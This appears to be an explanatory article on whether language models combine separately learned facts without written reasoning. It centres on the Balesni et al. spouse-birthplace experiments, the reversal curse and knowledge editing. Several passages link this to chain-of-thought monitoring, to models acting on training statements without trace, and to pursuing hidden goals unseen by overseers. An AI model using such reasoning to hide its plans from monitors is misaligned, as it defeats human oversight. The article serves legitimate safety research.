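# Combining separately learned facts in language models, with and without written reasoning

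## What does it mean for a model to combine two facts without writing anything down?

Latent two-hop reasoning is the ability of a language model to combine two facts it learned separately and state the conclusion without writing out the step in between. Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay, and also that Hay was born in a city named Showing. A person who knew both facts could quickly say where Russ's spouse was born. Language models often get this question wrong, but get it right if they can first write down that Russ is married to Hay. Researchers have studied this failure since at least 2022. It is surprising because the same models can do much harder things, and it matters for how much of a model's reasoning a human overseer can expect to find in the text.

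Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up Russ, Hay and Showing as part of a fictional "Spouses" saga. The names are odd because they wanted the model to process each one as a single unit of text, which makes its answers easier to score and its internals easier to inspect.

### How a model stores and uses a fact

A large language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. The input is text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a whole sentence is written by repeating this step. The program picks a likely next token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on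 the longer text.

Models learn facts during training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns to complete "The capital of France is" correctly because doing so makes many documents easier to predict. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and experimenters use it to teach a pretrained model new facts, such as whom Russ married. In both cases, the fact is stored somewhere in the parameters, and the text that taught it is no longer in the model's input when someone asks a question.

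A model may be given the two facts in its prompt, or it may have to recall them from training. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the prompt also states that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, the model only has to find and connect those facts in the text. Without those statements, it must retrieve both facts from its parameters. Using training knowledge that is absent from the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning, and it is the harder and more interesting case.

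Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The text enters at the bottom, each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below, and the top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The network has to retrieve Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. Because each layer runs only once, in order, the lookup fails if the birthplace is stored in layers below the ones that retrieve Hay.

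A model can get around the constraint by writing out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. The program appends every written token to the input, so "Hay" re-enters at the bottom layer on the next pass, just as if the user had typed it. The model then only has to look up Hay's birthplace. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the chain of thought a form of working memory and point out that it is the only way for information to travel from later layers to earlier ones.

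A one-hop fact is a single stored relation between two things, such as "Russ is married to Hay". A two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", requires chaining two one-hop facts. The bridge entity, here Hay, links the two facts but does not appear in the question. In latent composition, the model combines the facts inside the network without writing an intermediate step. No-CoT accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer immediately.

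Experimenters have to make sure that the model answers at once. Balesni and his co-authors instructed their models to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer", and for the open models they also blocked every token that did not belong to a valid answer. They then checked that the bridge entity's name did not appear in the response, because a model that names it before the answer, as in "Hay, Showing", has written out its reasoning, however briefly.

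### The compositionality gap

A model may get a two-hop question wrong because it doesn't know one of the facts, such as whom Russ married, rather than because it can't combine them. To exclude such cases, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) counts only the questions whose two component facts the model knows. The compositionality gap is the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong.

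Suppose an experimenter asks a model 100 two-hop questions and the two one-hop questions that make up each one. For 80 of the 100, the model gets both one-hop questions right. It answers 20 of those 80 two-hop questions correctly and fails on 60, so the gap is 60/80, or 75%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 20 of the original 100, even if the model guessed a few of them correctly.

When comparing papers, it helps to check the denominator. Dividing the same 60 failures by all 100 questions would give 60%, and some authors' definitions could be read as allowing this.

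Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap persisted up to the largest model, with 175 billion parameters (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*). GPT-3 is now several generations old, but Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models with four short tasks, such as finding the capital of the country in which a park lies. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the model with one billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. Nearly all of this drop came among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink at all between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

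A model is usually said to "know" a fact if it answered the one-hop question correctly once, which it can do by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked for each fact in several paraphrases and kept only those that a model got right every time. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that would have passed the usual test failed this stricter one. Their questions were about dates and the order of events, so the percentages may not carry over to spouses and birthplaces, but the usual test should overstate what models know there too. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 80 were lucky guesses and that the model failed all 10 of the two-hop questions built on them. The gap among the remaining 70 is then 50/70, about 71%, because some of the original failures came from not knowing the facts rather than from failing to combine them.

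### What counts as chance

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with reasoning when it has guessed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on very simple two-hop questions. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and then says, for three others, whose birth year each of them shares. A model that picks one of the three years at random scores 33.3%. The test uses three people because guessing between two would score 50%, which would make a real ability harder to tell from luck. Similarly, if a model asked about Russ may only reply with cities from the saga, it will sometimes answer Showing without having connected any facts.

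Accuracy needs a baseline, and it counts an answer as a success only when the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. Researchers therefore also look at the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a single-token answer, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a question has 50 possible cities as answers. A model with no idea gives each city 2%, so its loss is ln 50, about 3.9. If training raises the correct city to 10% while another city stands at 12%, accuracy on this question is still zero, but the loss has dropped to 2.3, so the model has evidently learned something.

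A lower loss doesn't show what the model has learned, because the loss also falls when a model picks up things that have nothing to do with Russ, such as that the answer is always a city or that some cities come up more often than others. Nobody can calculate in advance what loss such a model should have, so Balesni et al. measured a baseline. They randomly reassigned the answers in the test set to different questions and computed the same model's loss on the mismatched pairs. The question about Russ's spouse, for example, was followed by the birthplace of someone else's spouse. Shuffling preserves the format and the mix of cities but breaks the link between question and answer. A model that has learned only what answers look like therefore has about the same loss on the true and shuffled pairs, while a model that has linked Russ to Showing has a lower loss on the true pairs.

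Accuracy and loss can disagree, which is the reason for reporting both. In one variant of the experiment, the two facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, separated by facts about ten other couples. No-CoT accuracy was at chance, but the loss was still below the baseline, so the model had learned some trace of the connection that accuracy did not reveal.

### Why experimenters invent their facts

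Real-world facts, which the literature on this problem calls natural facts, are hard to use in a test because a model may have already seen the answer to the two-hop question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To combine the facts, a model has to use the bridge entity, 1984, to link them. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" must occur together in many documents, and a model can produce the right country from that association alone. It can also ignore Johansson and answer "United States" because those words often follow "the country of". With either of these shortcuts, the model reaches the right answer without combining the facts.

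Yang and colleagues judged 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset to be prone to shortcuts. Removing such questions is laborious because the developers of most large models do not publish their training data. The team instead searched about 4.8 billion public documents and removed every question whose first and last items appeared together in any of them. Of roughly 100,000 candidate questions, 7,232 remained, and well over half of those ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a given person's birth year. The remaining questions are much less prone to shortcuts, but they cover a rather odd selection of facts, and the method assumes that the public documents resemble the private training data.

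Synthetic facts, which the experimenters make up and teach to the model, avoid most of these problems. No document written before the experiment mentions Russ's marriage to Hay, so the model cannot have memorized where his spouse was born. If the experimenters also keep the marriage and the birthplace in separate training documents, Russ and Showing never occur together, and the model can connect them only through Hay. The model could still guess the most frequent city, but the shuffled baseline accounts for that. A score above chance is then hard to explain without latent composition.

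A score at chance is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning a finished model on a few hundred fictional couples is an unusual way to teach it facts. In pretraining, a model sees a fact many times in varied documents. Balesni and his co-authors paraphrased every question and answer 30 times so that the model would learn the fact and not just a sentence, but they still warn that artificial setups can produce spurious failures. For more control, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on arbitrary symbols, so they knew every item it had ever seen. However, their model is less like the ones people use.

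### From trivia to behavior

Statements about AI systems can have the same structure as these facts about fictional marriages. Suppose a model's training documents say that assistants of a certain family decline to give tax advice. This is declarative training, because the documents state the fact and contain no demonstrations of an assistant declining. A user now asks for help with a tax return. The statement can affect the answer only if the model connects it to its present situation, in which it is an assistant of that family and has been asked for tax advice. The name of the family is the bridge entity, and the user has not mentioned it. If models can make this connection only in writing, a person who reads the chain of thought will see it. If they can make it within a forward pass, a sentence in the training data could change an answer and leave no trace in the text. How far results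 about Russ and Hay apply to such cases is open to dispute. Balesni and his co-authors note that the facts which matter for a model's conduct may already be in the prompt, or may be more salient in its parameters than trivia about a fictional couple, and in either case they could be easier to combine.

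## Do models combine two facts learned from separate documents?

In the most tightly controlled test of this question, models did not combine the separately learned facts. Balesni and colleagues taught four language models several hundred invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked where each person's spouse was born. The models could recall almost every individual fact, but did no better than guessing when they had to answer the combined question immediately. Balesni and colleagues first took this as a sign of a general limit on language models. They have since narrowed that interpretation considerably, but the result still stands.

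### How the experiment worked

The data consist of 693 triplets, each containing a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. The experimenters turned these into short question-and-answer exchanges between a user and an assistant, then fine-tuned the models on them. For every triplet, the training data contained both one-hop facts, with the marriage in some exchanges and the birthplace in others.

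For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the two-hop question, with two kinds of answer. In some exchanges the assistant gave the city immediately, and in others it first wrote the spouse's name. For the remaining 243 triplets, the experimenters kept the two-hop question out of the training data and used it for the test. They wrote each exchange in 30 wordings. For example, Russ "shares a marital bond with Hay" in one and "calls Hay their spouse" in another.

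Each triplet in the larger group thus supplies 4 × 30 = 120 question-answer pairs for training, and each held-out triplet supplies 2 × 30 = 60. The total is 450 × 120 + 243 × 60 = 68,580 pairs.

| Question in training | 450 triplets | 243 held-out triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the person's spouse? | 13,500 | 7,290 |
| Where was the spouse born? | 13,500 | 7,290 |
| Two-hop question, middle step written out | 13,500 | none |
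| Two-hop question, answered at once | 13,500 | none |
| Total | 54,000 | 14,580 |

The 450 solved examples show the models what a two-hop question looks like and what kind of answer to give, so a model cannot fail the test just because the question is unfamiliar. They also give the models a chance to learn to combine facts, but a model can fit the examples in two ways. It can learn to find the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace, which would also work for couples that are not in the examples. Or it can memorize the city where each person's spouse was born as a separate fact about that person. The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct city, so it is equally low in both cases.

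The held-out couples show whether the model combines facts or recalls a memorized answer. For these couples, it has learned who married whom and who was born where, but it has no memorized answer to recall. They are also the only couples whose facts it learned separately, because the written-out answers for the other 450 state the marriage and the birthplace together.

The experimenters ran this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alibaba's similarly small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

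### What the models could and could not answer

After training, all four models answered the one-hop questions almost perfectly but scored at chance on the held-out two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately. Since the models knew nearly all of the component facts, nearly every failure counts toward the compositionality gap, which was close to 100%. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured much smaller gaps in the Llama 3 family, but on quite different tasks.

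The models could usually answer the same held-out questions if they wrote down the spouse's name first, so they had learned the facts in a form they could use, not just as strings to recite. But they had no way to get from Russ to Showing within the network.

A model that scores at chance may still have partly learned a connection without ever ranking the right answer first. This partial learning would show up as a lower loss on the true answers than on the shuffled ones.

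For the two open models, Balesni and his co-authors found no such difference. The loss on the true answers was about the same as on the shuffled ones, so on average the models gave the answer "Showing" no more probability after a question about Russ than after a question about somebody else. The measure can detect a weak link, as it did for Llama in the variant that put ten other couples' facts in the same document. It found no link when the facts were in separate documents.

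The loss also has a weakness, because it averages over all the questions. If a model connected the facts for only five of the 243 couples, raising the probability of the right city from 2% to 90%, its average loss would fall by less than 0.08. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide a drop that small. Accuracy would be the better guide in this case, because the model would get about ten questions right and a guesser would get about five. Both measures are therefore useful, and both were at chance.

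### Did the training data cause the failure?

Half of the solved two-hop questions in the training mixture came with the middle step written out, which might have taught the models to depend on writing. To check, the experimenters retrained Llama on two reduced mixtures. One kept the immediate answers but left out the written-out ones, and the other contained only one-hop facts. Llama still learned the single facts from both mixtures, but its no-CoT performance stayed at chance. Its performance with written steps was much worse when training had included no examples of them.

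The one-hop mixture is probably the closest to ordinary text, where statements about a person's marriage rarely come with a question about the spouse's birthplace. The other mixture arguably gives the model a better chance, because it includes thousands of examples of the exact skill the model needs. Neither mixture helped, so the original result is unlikely to have depended on one particular training setup.

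The order of training does not seem to explain it either. In the comments on the authors' post about the paper, a reader suggested teaching the single facts first and the immediate two-hop answers afterwards. One of the authors replied that he thought they had tried this with fully invented facts, without success. The reader later tried it too and reported that it didn't work. This evidence is informal but consistent with the other results. The authors also tried two more invasive remedies. They forced the network to store the marriage in earlier layers than the birthplace, and they added a training signal that pushed it to identify Hay partway through the forward pass. Neither raised no-CoT accuracy on the held-out couples.

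### From "curse" to "lessons"

Balesni, Korbak and Evans first published these results in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. The title recalls the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" does not learn from them that B is A. All three had worked on the reversal curse paper, and one of them said in the later discussion that they had expected a similar result here.

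The 2024 version defined the curse as a complete failure to combine separately learned facts, and it raised the possibility that "general latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current LLMs". It described this limit as a benefit for safety. If models can plan only in writing, people can read the plans, which would make it harder for a model to pursue a hidden goal.

The authors later attached a notice that newer research contradicted some of the paper's key claims. In September 2025 they replaced the paper with a rewritten version under its present title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

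The revision did not change the experiment with the 693 triplets. It also kept the findings that the two remedies inside the network failed and that models do much better when both facts appear in the same training document or in the prompt.

In 2024 the authors wrote about separately learned facts in general, but in 2025 they limited the claim of complete failure to pairs in which both facts are invented and both were learned in fine-tuning. They did so because they had found that models can sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining, even though the two never appeared together. A single clear success of this kind refutes a claim of total inability, so the revised abstract describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". One author added in the discussion that accuracy in these mixed cases averaged only about 20%, and that they had not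 meant to suggest that the ability "just works".

They also gave less weight to their tests on real-world facts. In 2024 they cited these as further support for the curse, because leading models got no questions right without written steps in more than half of the question categories. In the rewritten paper, they put such results in an appendix as context and warned that a correct answer about the real world may come from memorization or a shortcut. The failures do not establish a general inability to combine facts either, because success varies widely with the type of bridge entity. On their dataset with shortcut-prone questions removed, Yang and colleagues found that the best models could combine facts latently in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in 5% when it was a year.

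The conclusion about safety changed the most. The authors now warn that a model may seem unable to do something only because the experiment looks nothing like the training of a leading model. They advise researchers to test directly whether written reasoning is a reliable guide to a model's behavior, by having one model carry out realistic tasks while another reads its reasoning. A reader objected that this was too dismissive of basic experiments, since one messy result doesn't rule out finding clean ones. An author replied that this was fair and that they might have "over-updated a bit" after unexpected results.

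### How far the result reaches

The most serious doubt is about fine-tuning, because the models may have stored fine-tuned facts differently from those they learned in pretraining. The authors raised this doubt themselves in 2024 and gave two reasons to think it was not a problem. First, the models succeeded with written steps, which suggests that the varied wordings had taught them usable facts. Second, researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text, models pretrained on invented text and models fine-tuned on invented facts. If fine-tuned facts show the same peculiar weakness as pretrained ones, the network presumably represents them in a similar way.

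This argument was reasonable at the time, but the team's later results undercut it. The reversal curse concerns retrieving a single fact, and two kinds of fact can behave alike in retrieval but differ in how easily they combine with others. The mixed cases suggest such a difference, because replacing one invented fact with a pretrained one turned complete failure into occasional success. Ryan Greenblatt draws the same lesson from the paper in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, so he tests models on facts they already know. When asked why real training makes a difference, a member of Balesni's team said they had no good explanation.

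One possible explanation is the number of facts in which the bridge entity appears. In this experiment, Hay appears in only two, the marriage and the birthplace, plus at most one two-hop question. Real people and countries appear in many more facts, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer. A reader of the post suggested that a model trained on only two facts about Hay may never form a concept of Hay that links many inferences, and one of the authors found this plausible. The paper also cites earlier work in which the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts affected whether small models learned to combine facts or just memorized answers. Balesni and his co-authors kept that ratio fixed, so their experiment did not test whether a different one would have helped.

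Some evidence from other groups supports this explanation over the one about fine-tuning. If fine-tuning alone caused the failures, models that learn everything from scratch should do better. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard transformer trained on an invented corpus answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity was absent from its two-hop training examples. The 243 held-out couples are in the same position. EleutherAI's *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also found signs that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer such questions directly, but only once if it can write out the intermediate step. Seeing Hay's birthplace stated on its own, in any number of wordings, may not lead the model to learn it the second time.

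The experiment also tests only one kind of question, a spouse's birthplace. The results of Yang and colleagues varied a lot between countries and years, so it would be useful to know whether models fail as completely on other invented relations.

The number of training runs is a smaller concern. The paper averages its results over three random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples, and one author said in the discussion that results varied a lot between seeds. The clearest example is the variant that put a couple's two facts in the same document as those of three other couples. The paper reports an accuracy of about 5% for it, but a reader who reran it with another seed got about 25%. He guessed that training usually strengthens memorization and only occasionally strengthens a real procedure for combining facts. No one has reported a similar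 run with facts in separate documents, but if such runs are rare, three seeds could easily miss them.

Finally, the strongest evidence covers only the two smallest models. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the experimenters could measure accuracy but could not compare the loss on true and shuffled answers. Llama's trace of a connection in the ten-couple variant was visible only in the loss, so a similar trace in GPT-4o would have gone unnoticed, even though one would most expect the ability to begin appearing in larger models. The experimenters say it is unclear how latent two-hop reasoning changes with size, and even GPT-4o is now well behind the strongest models.

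## Why does writing out the steps help, and when does it not?

The models that could only guess where Russ's spouse was born usually got the answer right once they had written one extra word, the spouse's name. Writing the name splits the two-hop question into two one-hop questions, which the models could answer. Each step still requires recall, though, so it fails whenever the model cannot recall the needed fact given the preceding text.

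### The rescue, token by token

Balesni and colleagues told their models to answer "step by step", and a correct reply about Russ was "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." The model could write most of that sentence about anybody, and needs stored facts only for the names "Hay" and "Showing".

Once the model has written "The person Russ is married to", the obvious continuation is the name of Russ's spouse, Hay. The model learned to supply that name from training on sentences like "Russ is married to Hay". The name can emerge as late as the top layer, because nothing else has to happen in this forward pass.

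The other is "Showing". A few passes later the input ends with "Hay, was born in", which is nearly the start of a sentence from the model's training. Hay's name is now in the text, so the lookup can begin at the bottom layer, as it did when the model learned the birthplace. Balesni and his co-authors suspect that the network's internal representation of Hay after the first lookup is good for producing the word "Hay" but not for looking up facts about Hay. Writing the word down would avoid that mismatch.

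Written steps also help during training. If the training answer includes "Hay" as well as "Showing", the loss covers both words, so training corrects each recall separately.

### What accuracy to expect

With written reasoning, a model answers a two-hop question by recalling two facts, so its expected accuracy is roughly the product of its accuracies on each. If it recalls the right spouse 95% of the time and the right birthplace 95% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, it answers about 90% of the questions correctly (0.95 × 0.95). On a chain of four such facts, it would be right about 81% of the time. The estimate ignores lucky errors, such as a wrong spouse born in the right city, and assumes that the model writes both steps. A score far below the product therefore suggests a problem other than missing facts.

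One failed remedy in the same paper fits this rule. The experimenters trained different layers on different facts, trying to store the marriage in earlier layers than the birthplace. This made Llama worse at recalling single facts, and its accuracy with written steps also fell, though not to zero.

In the main experiment, all four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so the rule predicts almost perfect answers with written steps. All four scored well, but GPT-4o did worse than its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and his co-authors call this odd. They suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may teach GPT-4o new knowledge in a form that carries over less well to new questions, as Wu and colleagues observed in 2024. This is plausible because they tested the single facts with the same questions they had used in training. A near-perfect score shows that a model can repeat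 a fact in a familiar setting, but the model may still fail to produce "Hay" in the middle of a longer sentence.

Written steps also help with real-world facts. Balesni and his co-authors asked 19 models 1,500 two-hop questions each. Many of the models failed in most categories when they had to answer immediately. With written steps, most had at least some success in half or more of the categories, but the Qwen 2.5 models did not. The team left out reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, because it could not always stop them from doing so.

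### Learning to lay out the steps

Letting a model write out steps also helps only if the model can write useful ones. This probably explains why Llama did so much worse with written steps after training on the two reduced mixtures, which left out the worked examples that name the spouse before the city.

Every version of the training data contained the same facts about the held-out couples, so the model must have learned something general from the worked examples about the other 450 couples. Most likely it learned to name the spouse first. A model that has seen only short replies about the saga, or thousands of replies that consist of one city, has not practiced starting with "The person Russ is married to", even if the instructions ask for steps. The worked examples may also have helped the model recall a fact mid-sentence, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

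A larger experiment from 2023 also supports this. In an earlier part of the series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

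Some of the questions required recalling one fact and doing one trivial operation, such as "Was Anya born in an even month?" The models could name everyone's birth month and had seen 25,000 solved examples, but they still failed when they had to answer immediately. They succeeded when they wrote down the month first, provided that training had also included answers in this form. Including those answers in training did not improve immediate answers. Comparisons were even harder. When the models had to say immediately which of two people had attended the better university, with 100 possible ranks, they did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million training examples.

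The models could do the operations themselves and had trouble only when they first had to recall what to operate on. GPT-4, for example, could tell without writing out the sum whether two numbers up to 12 added up to an even number.

The order of the written steps also mattered. When the biographies always gave the employer before the employer's city, a model could correctly name Anya's employer and then its city, but it failed when asked for the city first. The city depends on the employer, so the model had to write the employer's name before it could recall the city. Similarly, a model could often give a full birth date but not the year alone, because the year came last in the dates it had read.

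Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models cannot efficiently learn even one such operation without writing out the steps, and they confirmed in May 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on similar questions. Newer work suggests that the right training can improve on these results. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tested immediate answers to questions that require comparing, counting or sorting newly taught facts. The model averaged 29.7% correct after plain fine-tuning and 77.9% after training on multi-hop reasoning about the new facts. On comparisons, its accuracy rose from 33.6% to 84.7%.

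*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) describes another method, which produces the worked examples automatically. An AI agent breaks multi-hop questions into steps that use a new fact, and the written-out steps become training data. This in effect restores what the Llama ablation removed.

### Facts stored in one direction

Suppose the training documents had described the marriage only from the other side, as "Hay is married to Russ". To answer a question about Russ's spouse, the model would first need to get from "Russ" to "Hay", but training would have taught it only to go from "Hay" to "Russ". It would fail at this step even if it could write out its reasoning.

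A language model that learns a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other, which is called the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each given in 30 wordings but always in the same order. Some facts put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the name came first in training, the model never named the right person from the description, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

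The team tried fixes including a dataset more than ten times larger, other model families, and extra facts that appeared in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern, but none of them worked. However, a model that finds "A is B" in its prompt can easily conclude that B is A, so the failure comes from how training stores the fact, not from an inability to make the inference.

The same pattern seems to hold for real-world facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and his co-authors treat this evidence as tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data.

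Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Their task, which they call inverse search, was to identify a person from facts about them, such as being born in Princeton on October 2, 1996. Accuracy was virtually zero regardless of the prompt, training method or model size, unless the training data already stated the facts in reverse.

Writing out the steps helps the model answer the two-hop question because it can write down a useful word, the name of the bridge entity. The reversed question has no such word, though the model might still find the answer in a long chain of thought by listing candidates and recalling each one's spouse until it reaches Hay. That could work for a few hundred couples, or for the mothers of famous actors, but only if the right name is on the list.

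However, a reversed question is a fair test only if its answer follows from the fact the model learned. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B" can mislead for this reason. "Hay was born in Showing" implies that Showing is Hay's birthplace, but not that Hay is the only right answer to "Who was born in Showing?", since other people may have been born there.

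The known remedies change the training or the type of model. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, which reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. It also suggests that the curse went unnoticed for so long because most common facts appear on the web in both directions. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words in varying order instead of writing from left to right, are also less affected.

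*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the reversal curse occurs because a transformer fails to connect an entity it reads as the subject of a sentence with the same entity when it must predict it as the object. This closely resembles the mismatch that Balesni and his co-authors suspect for Hay. In practice, the cases differ because a model can write down a bridge entity it has just retrieved, whereas in the reversed case the retrieval itself fails.

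### Facts that replace older ones

Russ and Hay are convenient because the model has not already learned other facts about them. In practice, a new fact often replaces an old one, for example when a country gets a new head of state. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change such facts in a trained model without fully retraining it. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for editing methods, contains two- to four-hop questions whose answers should change after the edit.

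In one test, the researchers edited GPT-J, a small open model, to reflect real changes in the world. Every editing method except fine-tuning made the model state the new facts almost perfectly. The edited models did significantly worse on multi-hop questions than the original model, but writing out the steps raised their accuracy substantially. All the methods got worse as the number of simultaneous edits grew, up to 3,000 in the largest test. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that 1,421 of the benchmark's 1,868 real-world cases are two-hop questions, so most of this test uses the same kind of question as the one about Russ.

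The benchmark, however, mixes two kinds of question, which Shi (2026) separates in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. In the first kind, the answer is the edited fact itself, and in the second, the edited fact supplies the bridge entity. If an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, a question whose answer is "Japan" needs only the word that fine-tuning taught the model to produce. To name the head of state of that person's country, the model must use Japan to look up another fact. In the standard two-hop test, 241 of the 300 cases that Shi used for Qwen 2.5 were of the first kind, and plain fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of those right. On 213 questions of the second kind, it got about 30% right on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so an overall score hides most of the failure.

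The models gave all of these answers immediately. They recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and had known 86% to 91% of the second facts before the edit. Multiplying these rates predicts that a model that wrote out both steps would answer 83% to 91% of the questions correctly.

In 25% to 56% of its errors on the harder questions, depending on the case, a model answered with the edited bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" when asked for the head of state. This is the right first step of a chain of thought, but the model gave it as the final answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error with a different editing method, where the model gave the edited answer even when the question asked for something else. If such a model could keep writing, "Japan" would be in its input and finding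 the head of state would be an ordinary lookup.

Writing out the steps does not always help. *EngramEdit* (2026) compared eight editing methods on 3,000 MQuAKE cases, once with immediate answers and once with written reasoning. Its own method was substantially more accurate with written reasoning on two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions. Three of the others, including two that fine-tune a small part of the model's parameters, were less accurate with written reasoning on all three kinds of question.

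The method that gained stores each new fact under short sequences of words and makes it available when those words appear in the text. The paper suggests that writing an intermediate step puts the right words into the input and so triggers the next updated fact. This is a deliberate version of what happens with Hay. The paper offers no equally specific reason for the losses. Editing may have damaged the models' ability to write a coherent chain, which would fit the Llama ablation. Alternatively, a longer answer may give the old fact more chances to reappear. If the first written step names the person's former country, the answer will be the wrong head of state even if every later step is correct.

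Checking only the final answer would not show where such a chain went wrong, and would miss chains that reach the right answer through a wrong step. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter score, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is correct. When a model writes out its steps, this score can distinguish a failure to recall the new fact from a failure to use it in later steps.

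## When do models combine facts without writing out the steps?

Balesni and colleagues found that a model could answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in pretraining. Only the last case is good evidence that a model can combine facts it stored separately. The model may learn the answer directly from a shared document, and it doesn't have to recall either fact when both are in the prompt.

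### Both facts in one training document

The experimenters changed only one feature of the experiment on Russ and Hay, putting each marriage and the spouse's birthplace in the same training document, in that order. Llama 3 8B then scored above chance on the held-out questions, whereas it had scored at chance when the facts were in separate documents.

In these documents the birthplace came right after the marriage. Real documents usually have other material in between, so the experimenters tried two kinds of filler. Adding details about the couple, such as how tall Russ and Hay are and how often they go climbing together, left accuracy about the same. Adding facts about other couples lowered it. In one such document, a user asks whom Virgin, Russ, View and Just married and where those spouses were born, and the assistant lists the four marriages and then the four birthplaces. Accuracy fell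 to about 5% with three other couples in the document and to chance with ten, though the loss with ten was still lower than the shuffled baseline.

A model can do well in this setting without combining facts. During training it predicts each word from the words before it in the document. When it reaches "Showing", both "Hay" and "Russ" have already appeared, so training can strengthen the link from either name to the city. After enough repetitions, "Russ" alone may bring up "Showing", just as "Scarlett Johansson" may bring up "United States". This link can't form when the facts are in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. It fits the filler results, because details about climbing add no other cities, while three more couples add three cities that "Russ" could be linked to.

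In the comments on the post by Balesni and colleagues, a reader raised a stronger version of this worry, that the model may learn only which names and cities appeared in the same document. Asked about Russ, such a model would pick one of the document's cities at random. It would be right 25% of the time with three other couples in the document and 9% of the time with ten, and its loss would also be lower than the shuffled baseline. One of the authors replied that he was sympathetic to the view that success in this setting probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared the model's performance with guessing among the document's cities.

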